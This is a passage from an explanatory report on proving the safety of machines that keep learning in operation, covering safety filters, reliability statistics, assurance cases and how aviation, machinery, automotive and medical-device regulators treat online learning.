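A filter can also fail by blocking so many commands that the machine can't do its job. Qin and colleagues tested a filter that removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five of six simulated tasks, but the robots completed none of the tasks. The researchers had accidentally placed a forbidden zone across the robots' workspace, so the filter discarded at least three-quarters of all commands. Their original test counted violations but not completed tasks, so the filter had looked nearly perfect. Without the filter, only one task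 had a measurable success rate, and it was 2%, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a filter with a correctly placed zone would reduce task success.

### When no safe state is within reach

All these designs depend on the machine still having a safe action available. The arm can usually stop, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and an aircraft has to keep flying. If a hip brace cuts its torque while the wearer is leaning on it, the wearer may fall. Switching to a fallback works only while the machine is in a state it can recover from. ASTM counts it as a failure of the whole system when the fallback cannot keep the machine within its limits.

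The changes that make learning useful can also weaken the fallback. When the arm switches from cartons to iron fittings, the heavier load might halve its braking from 5 to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it would then need 20 centimetres to stop instead of 10. A monitor still set for cartons would act too late, even if it worked as designed. To stop within 10 centimetres, the arm would have to slow to about 0.7 metres per second. Engineers should design the fallback for the heaviest load and the weakest brakes, or measure the braking regularly and adjust the speed limit.

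### Fast adaptation inside a slow gate

Gating seems to give up the main benefit of learning during operation. Altawaitan and Atanasov's drone adapted to a heavier payload in about seven seconds, but a gate that needed 1,000 real trials would take far longer than the flight. Delay can also be dangerous, as it was for the cautious learner with the failing motor.

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by splitting the learning into two parts. The fast part adjusts a few quantities within approved limits, and a slower gate controls all other changes. The arm might estimate each item's weight during the lift, from zero to ten kilograms, and use the estimate immediately. Every 100 hours, the gate would test the new network across that range of weights. The network could then respond to a heavy fitting within one lift without any new parameters.

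Simulator testing works best when the fast part is very small. Three adjustable quantities with five test values each give 125 combinations, which a simulator can easily cover. Altawaitan and Atanasov's drone adjusted 100 numbers, and even two test values for each would give about 10³⁰ combinations. With that many, engineers can instead limit the effect of the adaptation, for example by capping how much it may change any command. NASA's F-15 had such limits but still rocked from side to side, because small corrections at the wrong moments can destabilize a feedback loop.

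The approved limits also have to cover the change that actually occurs. Weight, wind and gradual wear are easy to foresee, and bounded adaptation should handle them well. The objection still applies to changes that nobody foresaw. A drone that has just lost part of a rotor cannot stop and wait for the gate, as the arm can.

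## What evidence a changing system can supply

A gate can compare two controllers over a few thousand trials, but failures that happen once in millions of hours will almost never appear in so few. To show that such failures are rare enough, engineers need either a very long record of safe operation or a good argument for reusing an earlier version's record, and both are harder to get for a continual learner.

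### How many safe hours are enough

Suppose a machine has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If its failure rate λ is constant, the chance of such a record is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

λ < 3/T

Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes 30 million failure-free hours. Running continuously, one robot would need about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 robots would need about 3.4 years.

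A single failure in that time raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the fleet would need 47 million hours rather than 30 million. The test is also hard to pass. A fleet with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure, and even a fleet ten times safer would have at least one failure about one time in four.

These figures apply only if every robot runs the same controller throughout. The next table shows what happens if the controller changes and engineers can't count the hours run on earlier versions.

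| Fleet | Failure-free hours per version | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots, one model for 3.4 years | 30 million | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 robots, new shared model every week | 168,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 robots, shared update every 100 hours | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One arm that learns separately, update every 100 hours | 100 | 0.03 |

The weekly model falls short of even SIL 1, and the bound on its failure rate becomes available only when the next model replaces it. The record for the arm that learns separately is consistent with as many as one dangerous failure every 33 hours.

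The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Evaluators test a fixed snapshot, so once the system learns from its users, their results describe only an earlier version. One proposed remedy is to limit how far a model may drift from its evaluated state and re-evaluate it if it exceeds that limit. For a machine, the hard part would be choosing a measure of drift that tracks danger, since a tiny change in parameters can destabilise a feedback loop.

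### What a temporary drop does to the rule

The 3/T rule assumes a constant failure rate, and a temporary drop in reliability violates that assumption. If the rate varies, a failure-free record limits only the average rate over the recorded hours. Hours collected between updates provide no evidence about the failure rate in the minutes after an update.

The arm with the ten-minute drop would break even with the frozen arm if its failure rate during drops stayed below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing this directly would take about 167,000 failure-free hours of drops, or a million updates. A fleet of 1,000 arms would need more than 11 years to accumulate that many, and the learning method would have to stay the same throughout.

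NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in a footnote to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a system whose failure probability changes over time needs even more testing than one whose probability is constant, because testers have to sample each point in time separately.

### The classic arguments about testing

Butler and Finelli's main argument concerns software that does not change. Suppose a flight computer's probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

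They then considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how software improves as bugs are removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Three programs that vote on each command could be extremely reliable if they failed independently. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Several networks that learned from the same stream would probably also fail together, since a switch from cartons to iron fittings could degrade all of them at once.

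In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t₀ hours is only one in two. An observer who wants even odds of another billion safe hours must first see a billion safe hours, or start with strong reasons to expect them.

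They also showed that debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the software less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. But a bad repair can increase the risk without limit, and the only way to gain confidence in a repair from operation alone is to run the software for a long time afterwards, which is impossible for an arm that updates every 100 hours.

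Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) cites their work for the conclusion that test driving alone is an impractical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophic events. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance, and every software release could require starting the mileage count again.

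These arguments don't set one limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people often credited them with a numerical limit they had never proposed. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather. Faster computers have made far more simulated testing possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and detects every failure. Even expensive analyses deserve some suspicion, because those used to support claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, as Strigini observed in his talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025).

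### Reusing the record of an earlier version

Discarding all earlier evidence at each update seems too strict. If a new controller differs only slightly from one with millions of safe hours, those hours should count as some evidence that it is safe. An assessor can use Bayesian inference to include them, starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and revising it after seeing test results. When failures are very rare, however, the choice of prior can largely determine the result.

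Conservative Bayesian inference limits this influence. The assessor states only a few beliefs that are easy to defend, and the method finds the least favourable result among all priors consistent with them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new version that is probably no worse than the old one. Let p be the old version's known chance of failure each time it has to act, and c the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Before any tests, the new version's expected chance of failure could be as high as

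cp + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p)c

The formula assumes that a worse version could fail every time. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 99%, the result is about 0.01, a thousand times the old figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about whether the new version is worse.

Testing reduces this figure quickly, because a version that failed every time would soon be noticed. After 1,000 trials without failure, the same model gives a worst-case expected chance of failure of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor had been only 50% confident, it would be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The 3/T rule, which ignores the old version, would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻³ from the same trials. Most of the result's apparent strength comes from the belief that the new version is no worse, so that belief needs its own good evidence.

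Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be at least as good. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old version had a 90% chance of having a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 trials and a 10% chance of having a rate of 1 in 10. The new version has the same rate in the good case, but its rate in the bad case improves to 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 trials would almost certainly reveal the old bad case, but would miss the new one more than a third of the time. After 1,000 trials without failure, using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected failure probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵, when the correct figure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

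Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extended the method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their numerical example, the assessor was 90% confident that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving, a judgement based on a fall in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replaced about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the winter record raised confidence in the safety target from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving would have added little. The car's software stayed the same throughout, and they left software updates to future work.

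For a continual learner, the "no worse" assumption is false whenever an update temporarily lowers performance on earlier tasks. An update gate can keep those versions from controlling the motors, so the assumption has to hold only for versions the gate accepts. A few thousand trials at the gate can show that a new version crushes cartons no more often than the old one, but that is too few to show directly that one-in-a-million failures have not become more common.

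Uncertainty also accumulates over many updates. If each new version has a 99% chance of being no worse than the last, and these chances are independent, the chance that none of the 88 updates in a year makes the system worse is 41%. Without independence, it could be as low as 12%. A gate that compares each new version with a fixed reference version avoids this chain of comparisons, though the reference version's record becomes less relevant as the work changes.

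Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, but they assume that failures occur in separate trials with one fixed probability. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative approach to cover doubt about the statistical model itself, which is useful for learners because their failures may cluster after an update.

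### Spreading the chance of error over many updates

Even if every version gets its own test, the chances of wrongly approving a bad version add up, as they do for an update gate. One solution is to set a total error budget δ and allow update i an error chance of

δ/(i(i + 1))

Since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds δ, however many updates there are. With δ = 5%, the first update gets 2.5% and the 88th gets about 0.0006%.

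The required test time grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. A failure-free test with error chance ε takes ln(1/ε)/λ hours, so the first update needs 3.7/λ hours and the 88th needs 12/λ, roughly three times as long for a permitted error almost 4,000 times smaller. Engineers also don't have to decide in advance how many updates the machine will receive, as they would if they divided the total permitted error equally among updates.

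The budget limits only errors due to chance in testing. Every version still needs its own evidence, and at 10⁻⁷ per hour the first test alone would take 37 million hours. The method also assumes that the tested parameters are the ones that control the machine. If the arm keeps learning after the test, the budget does not cover a drop that occurs in an untested version.

### Evidence about the parts that stay the same

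A proof about the update procedure could cover versions that don't exist yet. The strongest such proofs don't depend on what the network has learned. If engineers prove that a filter keeps the arm below a certain speed whatever the network outputs, the proof remains valid after every update, as long as the filter, the machine and its sensors still match the proof's assumptions. Proofs about learning itself have been less useful so far. For example, STABLE's bound doesn't cover the period just after a switch, when performance is most likely to drop.

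Littlewood and Strigini raise two general objections to relying on proofs, which are that a proof may contain a mistake and that it applies to a formal description rather than to the real machine. Checking the proof by computer greatly reduces the first problem but not the second. A proof that the arm can always stop within ten centimetres doesn't guarantee that the real arm will do so if its iron fittings are heavier than the model assumed.

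A weaker alternative is to rely on the procedure's past success. If n updates have all been harmless and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the track record of a development method puts the chance that the next one is harmless at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a year of 88 harmless updates, there is still a one-in-90 chance that the next will do damage. Reducing that to one in 100,000 would take about 100,000 harmless updates. The formula also assumes that every update is the same kind of trial, so a long record with similar cartons would provide little evidence about the first iron fittings.

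Evidence about the arm's stop function is much easier to gather because the function doesn't learn. Suppose it fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, and the learner makes a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours. If the two kinds of failure are independent, dangerous movements that the function fails to stop occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Confirming the stop function's failure rate takes 30,000 successful stops. In normal work, 1,000 arms would need 3.4 years to produce that many, but engineers could trigger one stop a minute on a test arm and finish in three weeks. They would not have to repeat the tests just because the network had changed.

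A drop in performance can still undermine this argument. If the learner made a dangerous movement every hour during a drop, the combined rate would rise to 10⁻⁴ per hour, even with the same stop function. The movements might also be faster or more awkward than those in the test. Engineers should therefore include the movements of badly performing networks in the stop tests, and set a limit on how often the learner may trigger a stop before the system removes its control of the arm.

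### Assurance cases that change with the machine

An assurance case for a frozen machine can consist of an argument that the tested design is safe. For a learner, it must also cover how the machine will stay safe as it changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this forward-looking role of safety arguments for automated vehicles, which may go through many revisions. Researchers have recently tried to automate some of those revisions.

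Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach a numerical opinion to each claim in the argument. After r successful observations and s violations, the opinion consists of

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Eight successes and two violations give a belief of 0.67, with disbelief and uncertainty at 0.17 each. More observations reduce the uncertainty, whether they are successes or violations.

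The method was tested on a simulated car that detects traffic cones near roadworks. Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During the drives, a monitor examined ten video frames at a time and recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Adding ten frames with two violations to the earlier record would have lowered the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so after combining the old and new evidence, the update rule also moves some belief directly to disbelief. In the simulation, belief in the claim fell after violations and recovered slowly.

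This fast reaction would be useful during a temporary drop, but the resulting belief is no longer an ordinary estimate of the failure probability. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately chose responsiveness over that interpretation. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent of the next, but a drop would affect many groups in a row. The simulator gave the monitor the cones' positions, so a real arm would need another way to detect what its controller had missed.

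CUBICS addresses a different weakness, that a good average can hide a dangerous situation. It keeps a separate opinion for each operating situation, such as clear daylight or rain at night. If the system gives one situation a probability of 80%, it assigns 80% of the new observation to that situation and the rest to others. In a synthetic test with eight situations, the estimates approached the known success rates over 5,000 cycles.

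Herd, Kelly and Trapp then applied the method to an image detector and a set of road photographs. The detector found 65% of people overall, but only five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For those foggy conditions, CUBICS gave an estimate of 25% with high uncertainty. An overall score alone would not have shown the poor result or the shortage of data.

CUBICS assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays fixed, and it never gives old observations less weight. A temporary drop in performance violates that assumption. If the arm handles a million items with 99% success and then 1,000 with 50% success, its cumulative success rate falls only to 98.95%. One possible improvement is to treat the time since the last update as part of the situation, with separate records for the first minute, the next ten minutes and so on. This would make repeated drops visible, although each record would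 contain fewer observations.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. The example robot patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a second. Its safety argument is maintained by software that regenerates parts of it whenever the results of a probabilistic analysis change. The paper also proposes reopening a claim when confidence falls below a set level, such as 95%, but implements only the design stage. The demonstration therefore shows that software can keep a safety argument consistent with new analyses, but does not show that it can recognise when a learning robot has become unsafe.

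Keeping the argument consistent is still worthwhile. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends giving separate version numbers to the specifications of each component's assumptions and guarantees, and lists certification over a system's whole life as an open challenge. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that a fleet may run several versions at once, so engineers must check that the versions interact safely. It also says someone must update and approve the assurance case after each change. For 1,000 arms that learn separately, approving every change would mean nearly 88,000 approvals a year.

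## What regulators and standards allow

None of the main rules for aircraft, machinery, cars and medical devices puts a number on how far a learner's performance may fall after an update, or for how long. They mostly control who may change a machine's software and what evidence must come first. In December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Sector | May parameters change in operation? | Who approves a change? | Limit on a temporary drop |
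|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Europe | No | The aviation authority, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | None |
| Aircraft, United States | No accepted method yet | The aviation authority | None |
| Machinery, European Union | Yes, with conditions | The manufacturer, plus an outside body if the learner performs a safety function | No hazardous change, even while learning |
| Cars, UN rules | Not addressed directly | The national approval authority | No number, but no driving during a risky update |
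| Medical devices, United States | Yes, within reviewed limits | The medical regulator, in advance | Tests that the manufacturer proposes |

### Aircraft: frozen models only

Aircraft in Europe need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A 2024 EASA concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, which it defines as continuously updating parameters with data from operation.

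EASA limits the use of even frozen networks. Aviation engineers grade each item of software or hardware from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept nothing above level C for supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, and nothing above D for unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without answers. Designers can sometimes lower an item's level by adding an independent backup, but EASA does not allow this inside the machine-learning component. A learned controller whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner is therefore ineligible, whether or not it keeps learning.

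Formal rules are still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal is the first of two stages, and EASA allowed three months for comments on it, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The second stage will connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations.

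EASA's clearest statement on learners is that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments", which appears in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about the agency's proposal NPA 2025-07. Manufacturers are to train models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. EASA (2026) still called NPA 2025-07 a proposal in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The ban therefore rests on guidance and a draft, but it has much the same effect as law because a certified aircraft can't enter service without the agency's approval.

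In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where there may be no human present during the operation. Covering reinforcement learning doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, since engineers can train a controller this way in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

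According to the unsigned essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), the draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, much like the robot arm's separate training copy. The essay also says that the required assurance level could be lowered by one for systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

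The 2024 definitions leave some room for adaptation. A frozen network that receives an estimate of the payload's weight keeps the same parameters even if the estimate changes every second, so the ban doesn't seem to affect it. Altawaitan and Atanasov's drone, which refitted 100 of its network's parameters in flight, would clearly fall under the ban. A controller that updated itself every 100 hours is neither frozen nor continuously updating, so it doesn't exactly fit either of EASA's definitions, but the requirement for controlled changes would still exclude it.

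Engineers will also need an agreed way to show compliance. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027. The page lists no document devoted to online learning.

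### Learned and learning AI in the United States

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. For learned AI, the manufacturer can collect data in service and train a new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits the frequency of updates, and wants assurance methods for revisions to be proportionate.

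Nobody can qualify each version of an AI that keeps learning, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic. It warns that such systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken their original safety profile, and suggests they may need new regulations, perhaps with active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. According to flyingforaliving's personal blog, *Static vs. Dynamic*, the agency expects this work to stay in a discovery phase for more than three years.

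Recurrent certification would be better at detecting slow changes than temporary drops in performance. A yearly inspection could reveal that a controller had gradually become worse at landing in crosswinds, but it would almost certainly miss a ten-minute drop after each update unless the inspectors triggered an update and watched what followed.

The FAA accepts more risk in experimental aircraft and small drones than in scheduled passenger flights, which gives engineers a way to gain experience. For a small drone, it suggests that level D may be enough even where a failure could lead to loss of control. Small drones are therefore a sensible place to collect the missing data on learners. An airliner would still need much stronger evidence because its hazards and exposure to other traffic are so different.

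### Machinery: learning with conditions

The robot arm falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies to machinery from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that had no category for machine learning. It allows a machine to keep learning, but sets very different rules for learners that perform a safety function and learners that only do the machine's ordinary work.

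Annex I of the EU Machinery Regulation lists safety components and built-in machinery systems that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions. Manufacturers can't assess these alone and need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products against the law. The body can examine a sample design, audit the manufacturer's full quality system or inspect a single machine.

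If a learning network decides whether a person is close enough to trigger the robot arm's stop function, that network needs outside assessment. The arm probably avoids this requirement if its stop function is conventional and only the packing controller learns. The law therefore favors designs that keep a changing learner inside a fixed safety system.

The regulation places a category with a serious inherent risk in the strictest part of its list, which requires outside assessment, if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. The European Union can later move the category to a less strict part as knowledge improves. Better methods for evaluating learning safety functions could therefore change their approval route as well as their engineering.

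A rule in Annex III comes closest to limiting a temporary drop in reliability. Manufacturers must establish the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this expressly includes the machine's learning phase. The rule has no exception for short drops and no probability threshold. Both the ten-minute and one-second drops could break it if a worker were exposed, even though the arm with the one-second drop had fewer expected failures than the frozen arm.

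Self-evolving control systems that work with some autonomy must meet further requirements. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep those data for a year. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. For the arm, this would mean assessing the worst controller that an update could produce, as well as the one it ships with.

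### When an update counts as a new machine

Continual updates do not automatically require the arm's maker to repeat the original assessment. The European Union defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

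An update that the manufacturer planned does not meet the first condition for a substantial modification, however badly it turns out. Suppose the arm's 40th update makes it swing iron fittings too fast for ten minutes. The manufacturer foresaw that there would be updates, so this change is probably not a substantial modification. Even an unplanned change would not meet the definition if it required no new guard or reinforcement. The manufacturer must still correct a machine that no longer conforms and inform the authorities when it presents a risk. But those duties start once the manufacturer knows or has reason to believe that there is a problem, and a short drop in reliability could be over by then.

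The definition works reasonably well for changes like bolting a longer gripper onto an arm. It works badly for a learner because it depends on whether the manufacturer planned a change, not on whether anyone has tested the result. A notified body could partly fix this by approving an update procedure with limits and tests instead of a single set of parameters.

The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories. Many of the learning robots in published experiments could therefore operate without meeting any of these requirements. This is one reason a successful demonstration is weak evidence of what a factory is allowed to install.

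### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether "self-evolving behaviour" includes a network that is trained before sale and never changes afterward. The answer determines whether a notified body must assess, for example, a frozen network that detects people near a robot arm.

The narrow reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen network's behaviour has stopped evolving, and the requirement to assess a machine's future evolution makes sense only if something can still change. The drafting history also supports this reading. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems", which would have included frozen networks, but the final text replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour.

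On the broad reading, frozen networks also need outside assessment, because freezing a network doesn't remove the reasons for assessing it. Engineers still can't read its rules as they would read ordinary code, and its failures still depend on its training data. This reading holds that the network's behaviour evolved during training, through a machine-learning approach, and that the law doesn't require it to keep evolving after sale. Lawmakers might also have changed the wording to avoid tying the regulation to a definition of AI still under negotiation, rather than to exclude frozen networks.

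The narrow reading seems closer to the text, and the broad one closer to the purpose. A manufacturer that uses a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to ask a notified body before assuming it can approve the machine alone. Both readings lead to the same result for a network that keeps learning in service.

### What robot standards add

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, protects workers by limiting what a robot can do near them, mainly through functions such as protective stops, speed limits and separation from people. It does not limit how many cartons a learner may drop. Standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but following one is a common way to show that a machine is safe.

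One of its methods sets the distance at which a robot must begin to stop. It adds the distance the robot travels before and during braking to the distance a person could walk in that time, at an assumed 1.6 metres per second. In the earlier example of a faulty learner, the worker stood still and the arm needed 16.5 centimetres to stop. The whole stop took about 0.26 seconds, in which a walking person would cover 42 centimetres. The monitor would therefore have to act at about 58 centimetres, plus margins for sensor error and for a hand that reaches past the sensor. After an update, this distance remains valid only if the figures for braking and the monitor's reaction time still hold.

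IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, is more restrictive about learners. Its 2010 edition lists "dynamic reconfiguration" and the use of artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended in safety software at SIL 2 and above. A designer can still use these techniques but has to justify doing so. The entry applies to safety functions, so it doesn't rule out using a learner for other tasks, such as packing boxes.

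### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act does not prohibit high-risk systems from learning in service. Article 15 requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.

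That paragraph addresses feedback, as when a robot arm handles heavy items badly, starts refusing them and so collects less and less data about them. It does not address the stability gap, which can occur even with good data. The Act's general requirement for consistent performance is more relevant, since a controller that fell from 90% to 40% accuracy after every update would hardly be consistent. But the Act gives no number or time limit, so a manufacturer could argue about what is appropriate.

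Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. A provider could therefore make 88 such updates a year under one assessment.

The words "and its performance" could matter. If the arm's documents specified at least 92% success after every update, a fall to 40% would arguably be outside the predetermined changes, even if the update itself was planned. An assessor could insist that the documents also state the lowest performance during an update, though the paragraph doesn't expressly require this.

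The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to the arm through machinery's own rules rather than directly. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to European digital law, moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Products under Section A laws, such as lifts, must meet the requirements directly. For products under Section B laws, such as aircraft and cars, lawmakers write the requirements into each sector's own rules. New AI requirements for machinery are due to apply from August 2028.

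The machinery regulation will therefore apply without those additions for about 18 months. The change should spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, but Article 43(4)'s exemption for predetermined changes will not automatically carry over to machinery. In aviation, for example, EASA's proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 15's duty to control feedback. Article 43 is in a different section, so the agency can adopt that duty without the exemption.

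### Cars: approval of each version

Most countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require an authority to approve each type of car before sale. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. While active, such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The rule makes no exception for a system recovering from an update, so a drop in performance would violate it, but only once the drop caused such a collision.

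UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates. The manufacturer must have a certified process for managing them and must check whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, the approval authority must decide whether the existing approval still holds. When an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If driving during an update could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update has finished.

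This last requirement resembles keeping the arm still for ten minutes while it recovers, but it is unclear how the requirement would apply to a car that calculated its own new parameters. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and such a car would receive no package. The wording was clearly meant for updates that a manufacturer sends. An authority would probably still regard the car as departing from the approved type.

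In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves each software update in advance. The government can order a recall if a defect appears. An American manufacturer could therefore put a continual learner on the road with less prior review than in Europe, but it would have more of the responsibility for finding a dangerous drop in performance before it causes an accident.

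Two standards help manufacturers argue that their machines are safe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles from data collection to monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for an assurance case and for measurements that show whether its claims still hold in use. UL 4600 does not set pass marks for performance, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with good evidence about average performance unless the assessor also asked about performance in the minutes after an update.

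### Medical devices: approving the plan in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed route for planned changes. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a new device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

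The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers changes that engineers release manually and those that software makes automatically. It also allows for devices that adapt differently to different patients. Each change must pass the tests in the plan before release. This is an update gate with a regulator's approval, and its strength depends on the tests. A test at the end of training is enough only if the device never uses the intermediate versions.

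The law also protects against slow decline. Manufacturers often win clearance for a new device by showing that it is as safe and effective as an earlier one. They must compare it with the earlier device as the FDA originally reviewed it, not with a version changed since then under its plan. The original version thus serves as a fixed reference, like the first approved version at an update gate.

Automated insulin delivery shows that a regulator can accept adaptation in a device that acts on the body. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet Bionic Pancreas for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. The device starts with the wearer's body weight and keeps adapting its insulin doses to glucose readings. The FDA reviewed this adaptation as part of the algorithm, so the device doesn't need permission each time a dose setting changes.

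Automated insulin dosing is a favourable case for adaptation. The controller adjusts only a narrow set of dosing quantities, so it is much closer to the arm's adjustable weight estimate than to a deep network that rewrites its own controller. A sensor measures the result every few minutes, and the wearer can respond to an alarm. But too much insulin can cause unconsciousness, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

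An international consensus from 2019 advises most adults with type 1 diabetes to keep dangerously low glucose, below 54 milligrams per decilitre, to less than 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day on average. This is a clinical target rather than a legal limit on the pump. Because it is an average, one seven-hour episode a month would still meet it. A sensible rule for a continual learner would also limit the length of any single episode.

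### Should regulators ban online learning?

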